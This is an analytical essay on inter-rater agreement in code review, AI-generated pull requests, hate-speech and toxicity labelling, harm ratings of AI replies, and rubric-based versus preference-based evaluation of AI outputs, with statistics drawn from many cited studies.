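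The two versions differ for negative numbers. If `n` is −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. The request doesn't cover this case, so neither result is clearly wrong. But a reviewer who noticed the difference might strongly prefer one version, while a reviewer who missed it would think the choice was only about style.

### What reviewers find

Most problems that code reviewers report would not make the software fail. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted a defect as functional if it could cause a failure when the code ran. The others were maintainability problems, which made the code harder to understand or change, or broke a coding standard. Excluding false alarms, maintainability problems made up 77% of the defects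 at the company and 85% in the student reviews.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified over 1,400 changes that programmers made to code under review in two projects and found a similar balance, with about 75% addressing maintainability.

These proportions don't show how many functional defects reviewers missed. Developers at the company had already run quick tests, and the students had tested their code too, so many obvious failures were probably gone before the reviews began. The students' optional checklist had 22 items about functional defects and only 12 about maintainability, so it probably didn't cause the imbalance.

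In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. Most of the comments about defects concerned simple logic errors, and only five concerned security.

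The 14% may understate how often reviewers reported defects, because Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying, the sample would have left it out. However, interviews support the general finding. Several programmers complained that reviewers concentrated on easy matters like formatting, and one senior developer had seen them do this while missing security problems.

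Bacchelli and Bird argue that reviewers often miss a change's deeper faults because they don't understand the change well enough. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Most also said that reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, and many described it as deeper and more detailed. A reviewer can notice a badly named variable without knowing the rest of the program, but may need to know it well to see that a change will corrupt a database.

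### Confirming a defect and finding it independently

Two reviewers can agree about a defect once both have seen it, even if only one would have found it alone. In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) measured agreement both on finding defects and on judging defects that both reviewers had seen, using data from a German software project. Three inspectors worked in two pairs. Each inspector searched the code alone with a checklist and assigned every defect to one of eleven types, such as documentation, memory or naming. The pair then met to decide which defects were real.

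| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Defects logged after the meeting | 432 | 173 |
| Defects that both inspectors had found alone | 99 (23%) | 41 (24%) |
| Kappa for the type of those shared defects | 0.66 | 0.82 |

When both inspectors found a defect, they usually agreed on its type, but they seldom found the same defects. Assuming the inspectors found all the logged defects before the meeting, positive agreement on which defects were present was only about 37% for the first pair and 38% for the second.

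El Emam and Wieczorek explain the small overlap by the inspectors' specialisation in different types of defect, so it doesn't mean that the inspectors were careless. On average, an inspector found at most 62% of the defects the pair logged, so the second inspector added a lot. Two inspectors with the same specialism might have agreed more but found fewer defects between them. Because of this specialisation, capture-recapture would probably overestimate the number of undiscovered defects here.

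The kappas cover only defects that both inspectors found, which may have been easier to classify than the rest. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated how each inspector would have classified the other logged defects, and kappa was almost always above 0.6. This supports their conclusion that the categories were clear, but they assumed in the simulation that the defects were real.

There is less evidence about how often reviewers agree that a reported defect is real. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite research by Siy and Votta in which 22% of code inspection findings were false alarms. In the open-source projects, programmers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments. Both results suggest that reviewers accept most reports, although programmers may discard a comment that is correct but unimportant. These decisions also usually follow a discussion, so they don't measure how often two people would independently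 reach the same verdict.

Raters agree less when the categories require more interpretation. In *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023), two raters agreed well on most questions about the history of known bugs. But they agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha below 0.667, the study's threshold) on the type of bug and on whether reviewers' changes had covered the bug. Many disagreements were about emphasis. For example, one rater might label a discussion as being about a solution's design and the other as being about its intended use, and both could be right.

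### Detection by individuals and teams

A review team can find most of the defects in a program even if each member finds relatively few. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of defects. If every defect is equally hard to find and reviewers work independently, a team of $n$ people who each find a share $r$ of the defects will together find

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

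A team of two would find 60% if each person found about 37%, and a team of four would do so if each found about 20%.

Boehm and Basili's estimate doesn't show how well a single reviewer performs. It may also be too high because it leaves out defects that nobody discovered. The CriticGPT project avoided this problem by planting bugs.

### Readability and design flaws

Programmers seem to agree much less on whether code is readable than on what type of defect it has. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova et al., 2024), 390 programmers rated 120 short programs written by ChatGPT, and their agreement on readability was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.14).

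The same research group then repeated the exercise with ten programmers from one company, who all rated the same 30 programs. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, report an intraclass correlation of 0.78 and conclude that programmers with similar backgrounds can agree about readability. They suggest that agreement improved because the ten programmers had worked on a shared codebase and the new data had no missing ratings.

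The increase from 0.14 to 0.78 may be partly an effect of the statistics. An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of one rater or of the average of all the raters, which is always higher when raters agree at all. If one rater's reliability is $\rho$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If 0.78 is the reliability of ten programmers' average rating, the reliability of one programmer's rating is about 0.26. In that case, the colleagues agreed somewhat more than the larger group did, but any two of them would still often have disagreed. If 0.78 is the reliability of a single programmer's rating, working together seems to increase agreement greatly.

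Agreement also varied between aspects of readability. The intraclass correlation was 0.80 for how deeply loops and conditions were nested inside one another, 0.67 for whether names were clear, and 0.53 for whether the code used familiar patterns. Agreement was no better than chance on the balance of coloured blocks on the screen, and Sergeyuk and colleagues suspect that the programmers didn't understand the question.

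Programmers did not always agree more on questions that seem more factual. They agreed less on whether code used named constants instead of unexplained numbers (0.69) than on whether its goal was clear (0.79). This may be because the programs differed more in how clear their goals were.

Programmers also disagree about "design smells", signs that code is badly organised. Two common examples are the God Class, a part of a program that does too much, and Feature Envy, where a function relies more on another part's data than on its own. *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* found that raters judged these smells differently. It attributes this partly to subjectivity and suggests that raters may have lacked training and experience. Training could help if the raters didn't know the definitions, but they might still disagree about when a class does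 too much.

In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023), early-career developers judged whether classes (units of code that group data and functions) were problematic. Agreement averaged just over 55% per class and ranged from 49% to 67%. The developers' verdicts correlated with the reference labels at about 0.3 on average. If their mistakes were independent and they called about half of the classes problematic, a correlation of that size would produce about 54.5% agreement, close to the actual figure. Their low agreement may therefore have come from difficulty spotting problems as well as from differences in taste.

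Poor design can make software measurably slower to change. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same things but differed in how easy they were to change. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the worse system and 36% longer to fix errors in it. A preference for one design over another can therefore be right or wrong, at least in part. But reviewers have to predict these delays before anyone has tried to change the code, and the delays depend on what changes people will want.

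### Would maintainers merge AI-written code?

Passing tests is much easier for AI systems than writing code that a project will accept. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

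The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. With so few changes, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Some rejections may have happened because standards had changed since the original decision, or because the maintainers didn't have the automatic checks they normally use. But the maintainers also judged these changes to be, on average, 90% of the way to mergeable, which METR takes as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective.

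METR used the 68% to adjust its results for noise in maintainers' decisions. Even after this adjustment, it found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Those two differences imply that the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR's adjustment divides this by 0.68, which gives about 58%. That would be the true share of mergeable changes if maintainers accepted 68% of the mergeable ones and no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of the bad ones, the true share would be about 51%. The adjustment could therefore slightly overstate the models' performance, but it could also understate it if maintainers recognised some of the human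 changes and were more inclined to accept them.

The study doesn't show how often two maintainers agree about the same AI-written change. One project had two maintainers, but METR divided the changes between them at random. If both had reviewed even a small sample of the same changes, METR could have separated differences between maintainers from differences between changes.

### Broken behaviour, project rules and taste

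Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Maintainers therefore rejected some code for how it behaved even though it had passed the tests. The news site The Decoder emphasises that many of the rejections were for fundamental functional errors rather than style.

The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus had fewer changes that failed the tests and more whose only recorded problem was quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

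Differences of taste over nearly finished work can explain only part of the gap between tests and maintainers. When METR also counted changes as successful if maintainers considered them more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell only from 35 points to 24.

Because each rejection has only one main reason, the results don't show how many changes had several kinds of problem. An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), recorded each problem separately. Its researchers, who were not maintainers of the projects, reviewed 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge.

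| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main behaviour missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar technical checks | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Four changes are too few to estimate rates, but they show that "quality" covers different kinds of judgment. Reviewers can check formatting with a tool and can usually tell whether a required document is missing. Rejecting a working change because it has no documentation is not a matter of taste. Reviewers probably agree less about whether code is hard to maintain.

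METR estimated that the four changes that passed the tests would each take 26 minutes to fix on average. In ordinary code review, an author would receive comments and try again, but the models in both studies had only one attempt. METR suggests that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so current models may have lower rejection rates.

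## Toxicity and policy-violation labels in content moderation

Online platforms have written rules about threats, harassment and hate speech. The evidence suggests that people agree about whether a post breaks a rule mainly when the rules are detailed, even if they disagree about how offensive the post is.

### Asking for a reaction or applying a rule

Suppose someone replies to a post about housing with "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote." A platform could ask raters whether the reply is toxic, or whether it breaks a rule against attacking people for their race, religion, sex or disability. Raters judge toxicity by their own reactions, which differ. The question about the rule has a more definite answer. If "people like you" means people with that opinion about housing, the reply doesn't break the rule, however offensive anyone finds it.

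*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling surveys what raters believe, so disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive labelling, the dataset's creators write down one standard and ask raters to apply it, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the standard or that it is unclear. Many datasets fall between the two. One gave raters eleven criteria for hate speech, but these included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which each rater had to decide personally.

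To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 crowdworkers label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

One of the two labels made up about 80% of verdicts in every group (back-calculated from the table), so chance agreement was similar across groups and prevalence doesn't explain the difference.

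The group with the one-sentence definition also had to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, meaning that it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members. They disagreed as much as the people who gave their own opinions, and on much the same posts. Telling raters to apply a rule therefore improved agreement only when the rule was detailed.

People probably agree more about ordinary posts than the 0.20 suggests, because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. This selection can't explain the differences between the groups, since they all judged the same posts. But detailed rules would probably add less agreement in a normal mix of posts, where most are plainly harmless. The experiment also measured only how consistently people applied the criteria, not how correctly.

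### Short definitions change verdicts but not agreement

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) found that giving raters a short definition doesn't improve agreement much. The researchers asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis, and 25 of them, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the rule did not consistently raise it. The researchers themselves, who knew the published definitions, reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets.

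The rule did change what people thought Twitter should do. People who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for people who didn't. People who saw the rule also gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases.

The rule had little effect on which tweets people considered worst. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups. This can happen despite low agreement because averaging over 25 or 31 people removes most of the differences between individuals. If one rater's reliability is 0.2, the formula for averaged ratings predicts a correlation of about 0.87 between two such groups, even if the rule has no effect. The average of a large panel is therefore a fairly stable measure of how hateful people find these tweets, although one person's verdict is a poor label.

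### Reliability in larger datasets

For *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), crowdworkers judged whether 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment, with at least ten people rating each comment. The researchers tried several wordings of the question, kept the one that produced the most agreement, and removed raters who did badly on test questions, but alpha was still only 0.45.

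That figure comes from an unusual mix of comments. In a random sample, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of comments, so Wulczyn and colleagues added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The rate among these was 16.9%, which raised the rate for the whole dataset to 11.7%. Alpha could be quite different for ordinary comments, where attacks are much rarer.

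Wulczyn and colleagues also note that most comments did not get a unanimous rating. This is weak evidence that most comments are debatable, because with ten raters per comment, one rater's mistake is enough to break unanimity.

A majority label can hide a lot of disagreement about toxicity. *Venire* (2024), a paper on sending disputed moderation cases to a panel, uses a dataset in which five people rated each comment. If "moderately toxic" or worse counts as toxic, 29% of individual ratings were toxic, but a majority rated only 21% of comments toxic. Even if the raters all agreed on that 21%, more than a quarter of the toxic ratings must have gone to comments that most raters considered not toxic.

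Experts sometimes agree much more. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports kappas between 0.68 and 0.78 for two experts who labelled offensive statements in German, their severity and their targets. But *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts, with a kappa of 0.46. These moderators made such decisions every day, so experience and rules don't guarantee high agreement.

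Gordon and colleagues also describe the collection of about 24,000 tweets from which Röttger and colleagues drew the posts for their experiment. The labelling company reported 92% agreement on the full collection. A majority of raters labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but raters were unanimous in applying that label to only 1.3%. The 92% came largely from tweets that nobody considered hateful.

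### Separating stable opinions from noise

Gordon and colleagues wanted to measure how many people would disagree with a classifier's decisions, without counting raters' accidental errors as real opinions. They define a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers. For a yes/no label, the method has three steps.

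1. **Estimate the noise.** If a rater departs from the primary label with probability $f$, two answers from the same person will differ with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$. Researchers can measure $r$ by repeating questions, then calculate

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

2. **Correct the share of raters who flagged the comment.** If the observed share is $p$, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

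$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

with negative results set to zero and results above one set to one.

3. **Compare the classifier with the corrected opinions**, instead of with a single majority label.

For example, if raters reverse 18% of their answers, $f$ is 10%. The corrected share of raters who consistently consider a comment toxic would then be 37.5% if 40% flagged it, and zero if 10% did.

Few datasets repeat every question, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments with similar levels of disagreement. When a dataset has no repeats, they predict each person's labels from those of similar raters and treat the prediction errors as noise. In a toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, a Google company, the average estimate of $f$ was 12% using repeated questions and 16% using predicted labels.

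Estimating noise from pooled comments could erase some real opinions. Suppose one comment offends the same 10% of people every time, while 10% of raters flagged several similar-looking comments by accident. The method may then remove the minority's real objections along with the accidental flags.

The correction greatly lowered the apparent accuracy of toxicity classifiers. Models had reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 on the Jigsaw data, where AUROC is the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a non-toxic one. Even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority opinion would score only 0.73 against people's corrected opinions. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, where people mostly agree.

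An AUROC of 0.73 doesn't mean that 27% of people would object to a typical decision. Suppose that, after removing noise, 70% of people consider each of 10 comments toxic and 10% consider each of another 90 toxic. A classifier that follows the majority matches 88% of all opinions. It matches 96% of the "not toxic" opinions but only 44% of the "toxic" ones, because most of the "toxic" opinions are about comments it labels not toxic. For a yes/no classifier, AUROC is the average of these two rates, which is 0.70 here.

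How much rater disagreement matters depends on the classifier's purpose. If the classifier is supposed to predict whether users will find a comment toxic, the majority label is wrong for every user who was outvoted. If it enforces a specific rule, it would be better to compare its decisions with carefully checked applications of that rule, because a user's dislike of the rule is not evidence that the classifier misapplied it.

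### Severity and partial refusals

People agree most about extreme cases. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which crowdworkers agreed more at the ends of a hatefulness scale than in the middle. In another study they cite, people in all eight countries surveyed considered support for mass murder very harmful, but views of sexually explicit language varied widely by country.

Some invented numbers show how much this could affect measured agreement:

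| Item | Raters who would flag it | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to kill a named person | 98% | 96% |
| "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" | 55% | 50.5% |
| An AI reply that refuses to explain how to make a poison but names the main ingredient | 30% | 58% |

The partial refusal could divide raters because some will judge the refusal and others will judge the hint it gives by naming an ingredient. A detailed rule could settle the disagreement by stating whether such a hint counts as help.

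*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports how well raters agreed on harm, separately for eight AI models. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, to provoke harmful replies. Raters scored each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) and marked generic refusals, such as "I can't help with that". AC2 in the table is a version of AC1 for ordered scores.

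| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Ratings marked as generic refusals | Ratings of at least "mildly harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 63% | 19% |
| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 31% | 39% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 2% | 62% |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1% | 19% |
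| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 27% |

The models rank very differently depending on the agreement statistic. Raters agreed exactly on the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies much more often than for Pixtral 12B's, but alpha was about half as high for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ford and colleagues explain that raters who disagreed about the Claude models and GPT-5 mostly chose neighbouring scores, which AC2 hardly penalises. Across all the models, the most common disagreement was between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and raters almost never chose opposite ends of the scale.

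Ford and colleagues take the differences as a sign that some models' replies are inherently more ambiguous. I think generic refusals account for part of the pattern, because the three models with the highest alphas also refused most often. Ford and colleagues treated refusals as a separate level when they mapped disagreements, and they seem to have done the same when calculating agreement. Otherwise, the 64% agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5 would be hard to explain, since 89% of its ratings were "not at all harmful" and two people choosing at random in those proportions would match about 80% of the time. If refusals were a separate level, some of the high agreement on GPT-4o shows only that raters can recognise a refusal.

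Alpha was probably lower for the Claude models because nearly all their replies were harmless or close to it, which restricted the range of ratings. Restricted range explains less of the result for GPT-5, which received more harmful ratings than GPT-4o. GPT-5 almost never gave a generic refusal, so raters had to decide whether replies that engaged with a harmful request revealed too much. Different groups of raters judged the older and newer models, which could also have affected the comparison.

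In datasets used to train models for safety, people seem to agree more on harm labels than on rankings. Kappa was at most about 0.63 for BeaverTails' safe/unsafe label. For Safe RLHF's comparisons, it was at most about 0.33 for which response was safer and 0.38 for which was more helpful. Because the safety comparison also asked about harm, the higher agreement on labels seems to come from asking for a coarse verdict rather than from asking about harm, though one project's responses may have been harder to judge than the other's.

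### Differences between groups of raters

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected far more ratings per item than usual to see how opinions about safety vary. In the more closely studied part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 people for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast, leaving 104.

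Each person answered 16 questions about topics such as dangerous advice, bias, misinformation and brand promotion. Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe for that person if they answered "yes" to any question. By this definition, 33% of ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and the rest were unsure. Combining 16 questions this way can magnify mistakes, since one mistaken "yes" makes a conversation count as unsafe.

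Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. These two measures of agreement within a group can rank groups differently if one group gives the same answer to most conversations. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so the results may not hold for the wider population.

Google's trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled every conversation, and five experts checked each label. The expert label differed from the ordinary raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. Only the expert label was "unsafe" in 30% of conversations, and only the majority label was in the other 4%.

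A majority of 104 people rarely changes by chance unless opinion is almost evenly divided, so noise probably explains little of this gap. The experts may have noticed dangers that most people missed. They may also have been enforcing company policies, such as those on political topics or endorsements, that many users wouldn't consider safety issues. Researchers could test these explanations by showing raters the experts' written reasons and seeing whether they change their answers.

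### Whose standard the rules impose

Detailed rules can raise agreement by making all raters apply the same standard, but someone has to choose that standard. Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. If a platform bans a slur in all contexts, raters will agree almost perfectly about which posts break the rule, but the platform will also remove posts in which people quote the abuse they have received.

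Kraus and Kroll also object to exhaustive rules, but their reason is that strict definitions can produce labels few people would accept, as in the project on television violence. They would rely more on raters' ordinary understanding where users need to agree with a model's decisions, as with toxicity, and would make sure the raters represent those users.

Asking raters for their reactions still imposes a standard, because a classifier trained on the majority's reactions will enforce the views of whichever raters the developers happened to recruit. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that raters who are not Black are more likely to consider African American English toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random comments as toxic. A different pool of raters could therefore change the standard without anyone deciding to change it. A written rule at least lets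 people see the standard and challenge it.

Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it. They recommend recruiting diverse raters even when everyone has to apply the same rules. Platforms could also survey the people a rule affects before writing it, then ask raters to apply it. Platforms would then be using people's reactions to choose the standard while keeping individual moderation decisions consistent.

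To check whether raters are applying the same standard, researchers need to know which rule each rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most labelling projects don't record this, and proposes that raters report the relevant guideline along with the label. Two moderators who both remove the reply about voting would count as agreeing, even if one saw it as an attack on a protected group and the other as harassment of an individual. They might disagree about a post that breaks only one of those rules.

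## Whether rubrics raise agreement on strong outputs

Detailed rules greatly increased agreement about hateful posts, and many evaluators hope that detailed criteria will do the same for judgments of quality. A rubric is a list of such criteria that raters score separately, with the scores usually added into a total. Rubrics can produce almost perfect agreement when every criterion requires a specific fact. It is less clear that the total shows which of two strong outputs is better. When lawyers tried both rubrics and simple preferences on the same tasks, the preferences distinguished better between strong outputs.

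### One answer judged in two ways

Suppose an AI system gives a short answer about a sprained ankle. It starts with the most urgent advice, states a safe maximum dose of ibuprofen and says when to see a doctor, but it has no warning about blood thinners. A second answer includes that warning but is much longer and puts the most urgent advice at the end.

For a holistic preference, a rater reads both answers and picks one. One rater might choose the short answer because a worried reader can use it immediately, and another might choose the long one because it is safer. With a rubric, both raters would fill in a table like this:

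| Criterion | Points available | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a safe maximum dose of ibuprofen | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warns people who take blood thinners | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Puts the most urgent advice first | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 |

Rubrics can raise agreement because raters look for the same things. Without the table, one rater might never think about blood thinners. Each question is also narrower. Checking whether an answer contains a certain warning is much easier than weighing that warning against everything else in two answers.

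Here the raters can agree on every mark, and the long answer wins by 8 to 7. But whoever wrote the rubric decided that result by choosing how many points each item is worth. If putting the most urgent advice first were worth four points instead of two, the short answer would win by 9 to 8. The raters may still disagree about whether safety or convenience matters more, but their scores no longer reflect that disagreement.

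A rubric can also leave out something important. If the short answer told people to go running on the injured ankle, it would still score 7, because none of the four criteria covers that advice. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their benchmark of business school cases. Their rubrics show whether an answer meets each criterion, but not whether it contains false or unsupported claims elsewhere.

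Raters also need to use the same rubric. Patel and colleagues asked three people with experience of business school grading to write their own rubrics and then grade AI answers. Their scores often differed on the ten answers that all three graded.

Even with a shared rubric, a rater's overall impression can influence the score for each criterion, which is called a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this when crowdworkers marked more factual errors in responses that were merely off topic. If two raters have different impressions of an answer, a halo effect will push their scores apart on every criterion.

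### When criteria ask for specific facts

Experts agreed almost perfectly in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, November 2026), a study of a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that involve drawings, charts, scans and other visual files. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently graded the same piece of AI work without knowing which model had produced it. They marked each criterion pass or fail and wrote down their reasons. Two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time (kappa 0.996). The work passed about 70% of the criteria, so chance agreement would have been only about 58%.

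The wording of the criteria probably explains most of this agreement. Each criterion stated the expected value, tolerance or property, so the experts could check the work directly against it. Singh and colleagues say near-unanimity is to be expected for objective checks like these. They also limited the study to the more heavily weighted criteria to focus on substantive requirements.

Even so, 99.8% agreement is surprisingly high for people checking long lists by hand. If the experts made mistakes independently, each gave the wrong verdict on only about one in every 1,000 criteria. It would be useful for another team to repeat the result.

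Raters agree less when a criterion needs more interpretation. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable patterns in AI responses, pairs of raters judged whether each of 90 responses showed a particular violation and agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). HealthBench's physicians often had to use clinical judgment to apply a criterion, and they agreed 77.5% of the time.

Agreement can also vary widely within one rubric. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored emotional support from AI systems on three qualities. Weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The sample was small, and the confidence interval for "Endorse" runs from 0.04 to 0.64, but readers who saw only the average of the three would miss a potentially serious problem with "Endorse".

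Criteria that graders agree on almost perfectly may still fail to separate strong outputs. Four older models all reliably passed 6,396 of MKA's 14,284 criteria, or about 45%. The four newer models that Singh and colleagues tested passed more than 95% of these, so nearly half of the rubric was almost no help in identifying the best new model. On the harder criteria, the top three models scored 56.6%, 54.3% and 53.0%, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. An AI grader produced these scores, but the uncertainty came mainly from having only 200 tasks, so better agreement between graders would not have removed it.

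### Checklists and broad attributes for executive tasks

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides data for comparing preferences with two kinds of rubric. The researchers collected 413 business problems from 47 European professionals, such as a German personnel decision that requires consulting a works council. Six AI models answered each problem. Two evaluators with relevant experience graded every response independently, without knowing which model had written it.

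The evaluators ranked the responses by preference and scored each one from 1 to 5 on five broad attributes: domain knowledge, fit with the local market, reasoning, communication and practicality. They also used a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements written for that problem, marking each as met, partly met or missed.

The evaluators seldom gave opposite verdicts on a checklist item. In every field, the rarest combination was one "met" and one "missed". Random marking could not have produced this pattern. If evaluators chose "met" with probability $y$ and "missed" with probability $n$ at random, they would give opposite verdicts with probability $2yn$, both choose "met" with probability $y^2$, and both choose "missed" with probability $n^2$. Opposite verdicts could be the rarest of these only if $y > 2n$ and $n > 2y$, which is impossible.

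Some of this agreement may exist because nearly all the models met certain requirements and nearly all missed certain others. Arnal and colleagues turned the scores into rankings to see whether evaluators agreed about which responses were better, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

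| Basis of the ranking | Kendall's tau between evaluators | Pairs in the same order, assuming no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 67.0% |
| Five broad attributes | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 71.5% |

Scoring broad attributes barely raised agreement, and the specific checklist raised it only modestly. All three agreement figures are within the usual range for preferences between AI responses.

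The broad scores seem mostly to reflect each evaluator's overall opinion. An evaluator's attribute scores correlated with their own preferences at a tau of 0.77, but with the other evaluator's attribute scores at only 0.35. Scores on each attribute also correlated with the average of the other four at 0.63 to 0.82. This could be a halo effect, although better models may have been better on every attribute. The evaluators also used all three methods on the same responses, so they may have tried to be consistent.

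The checklists have a different weakness, which is that each one reflects the views of the person who wrote it. For 33 problems, the checklist writers also wrote ideal answers, which met 94.9% of the requirements, compared with 61.9% for the best model across the full benchmark. But people will naturally do well on a checklist they wrote themselves. There is stronger evidence that the human answers were better in the rankings by two other experts, who didn't know who had written each answer and preferred the human answer to every model's in 74% of rankings.

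### Lawyers using preferences and rubrics

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues tested whether each method could recover an order of quality that they had created. They took 30 tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting questions for a client interview, from a private benchmark made by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each document at each of three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions set the level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

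The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either compared all three pairs or scored all three documents with the rubric that Harvey's legal experts had written for the task. The lawyers switched methods with each new task. Altogether, they made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Pairwise preferences | Rubrics |
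|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgments for each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks in which the pooled judgments put excellent above intermediate | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order exactly matched the intended one, and random orders would average 0. The second row counts tied rubric scores as half a match, so chance would give 50%. By these measures, the rubrics did only a little better than chance, and they took more than twice as long.

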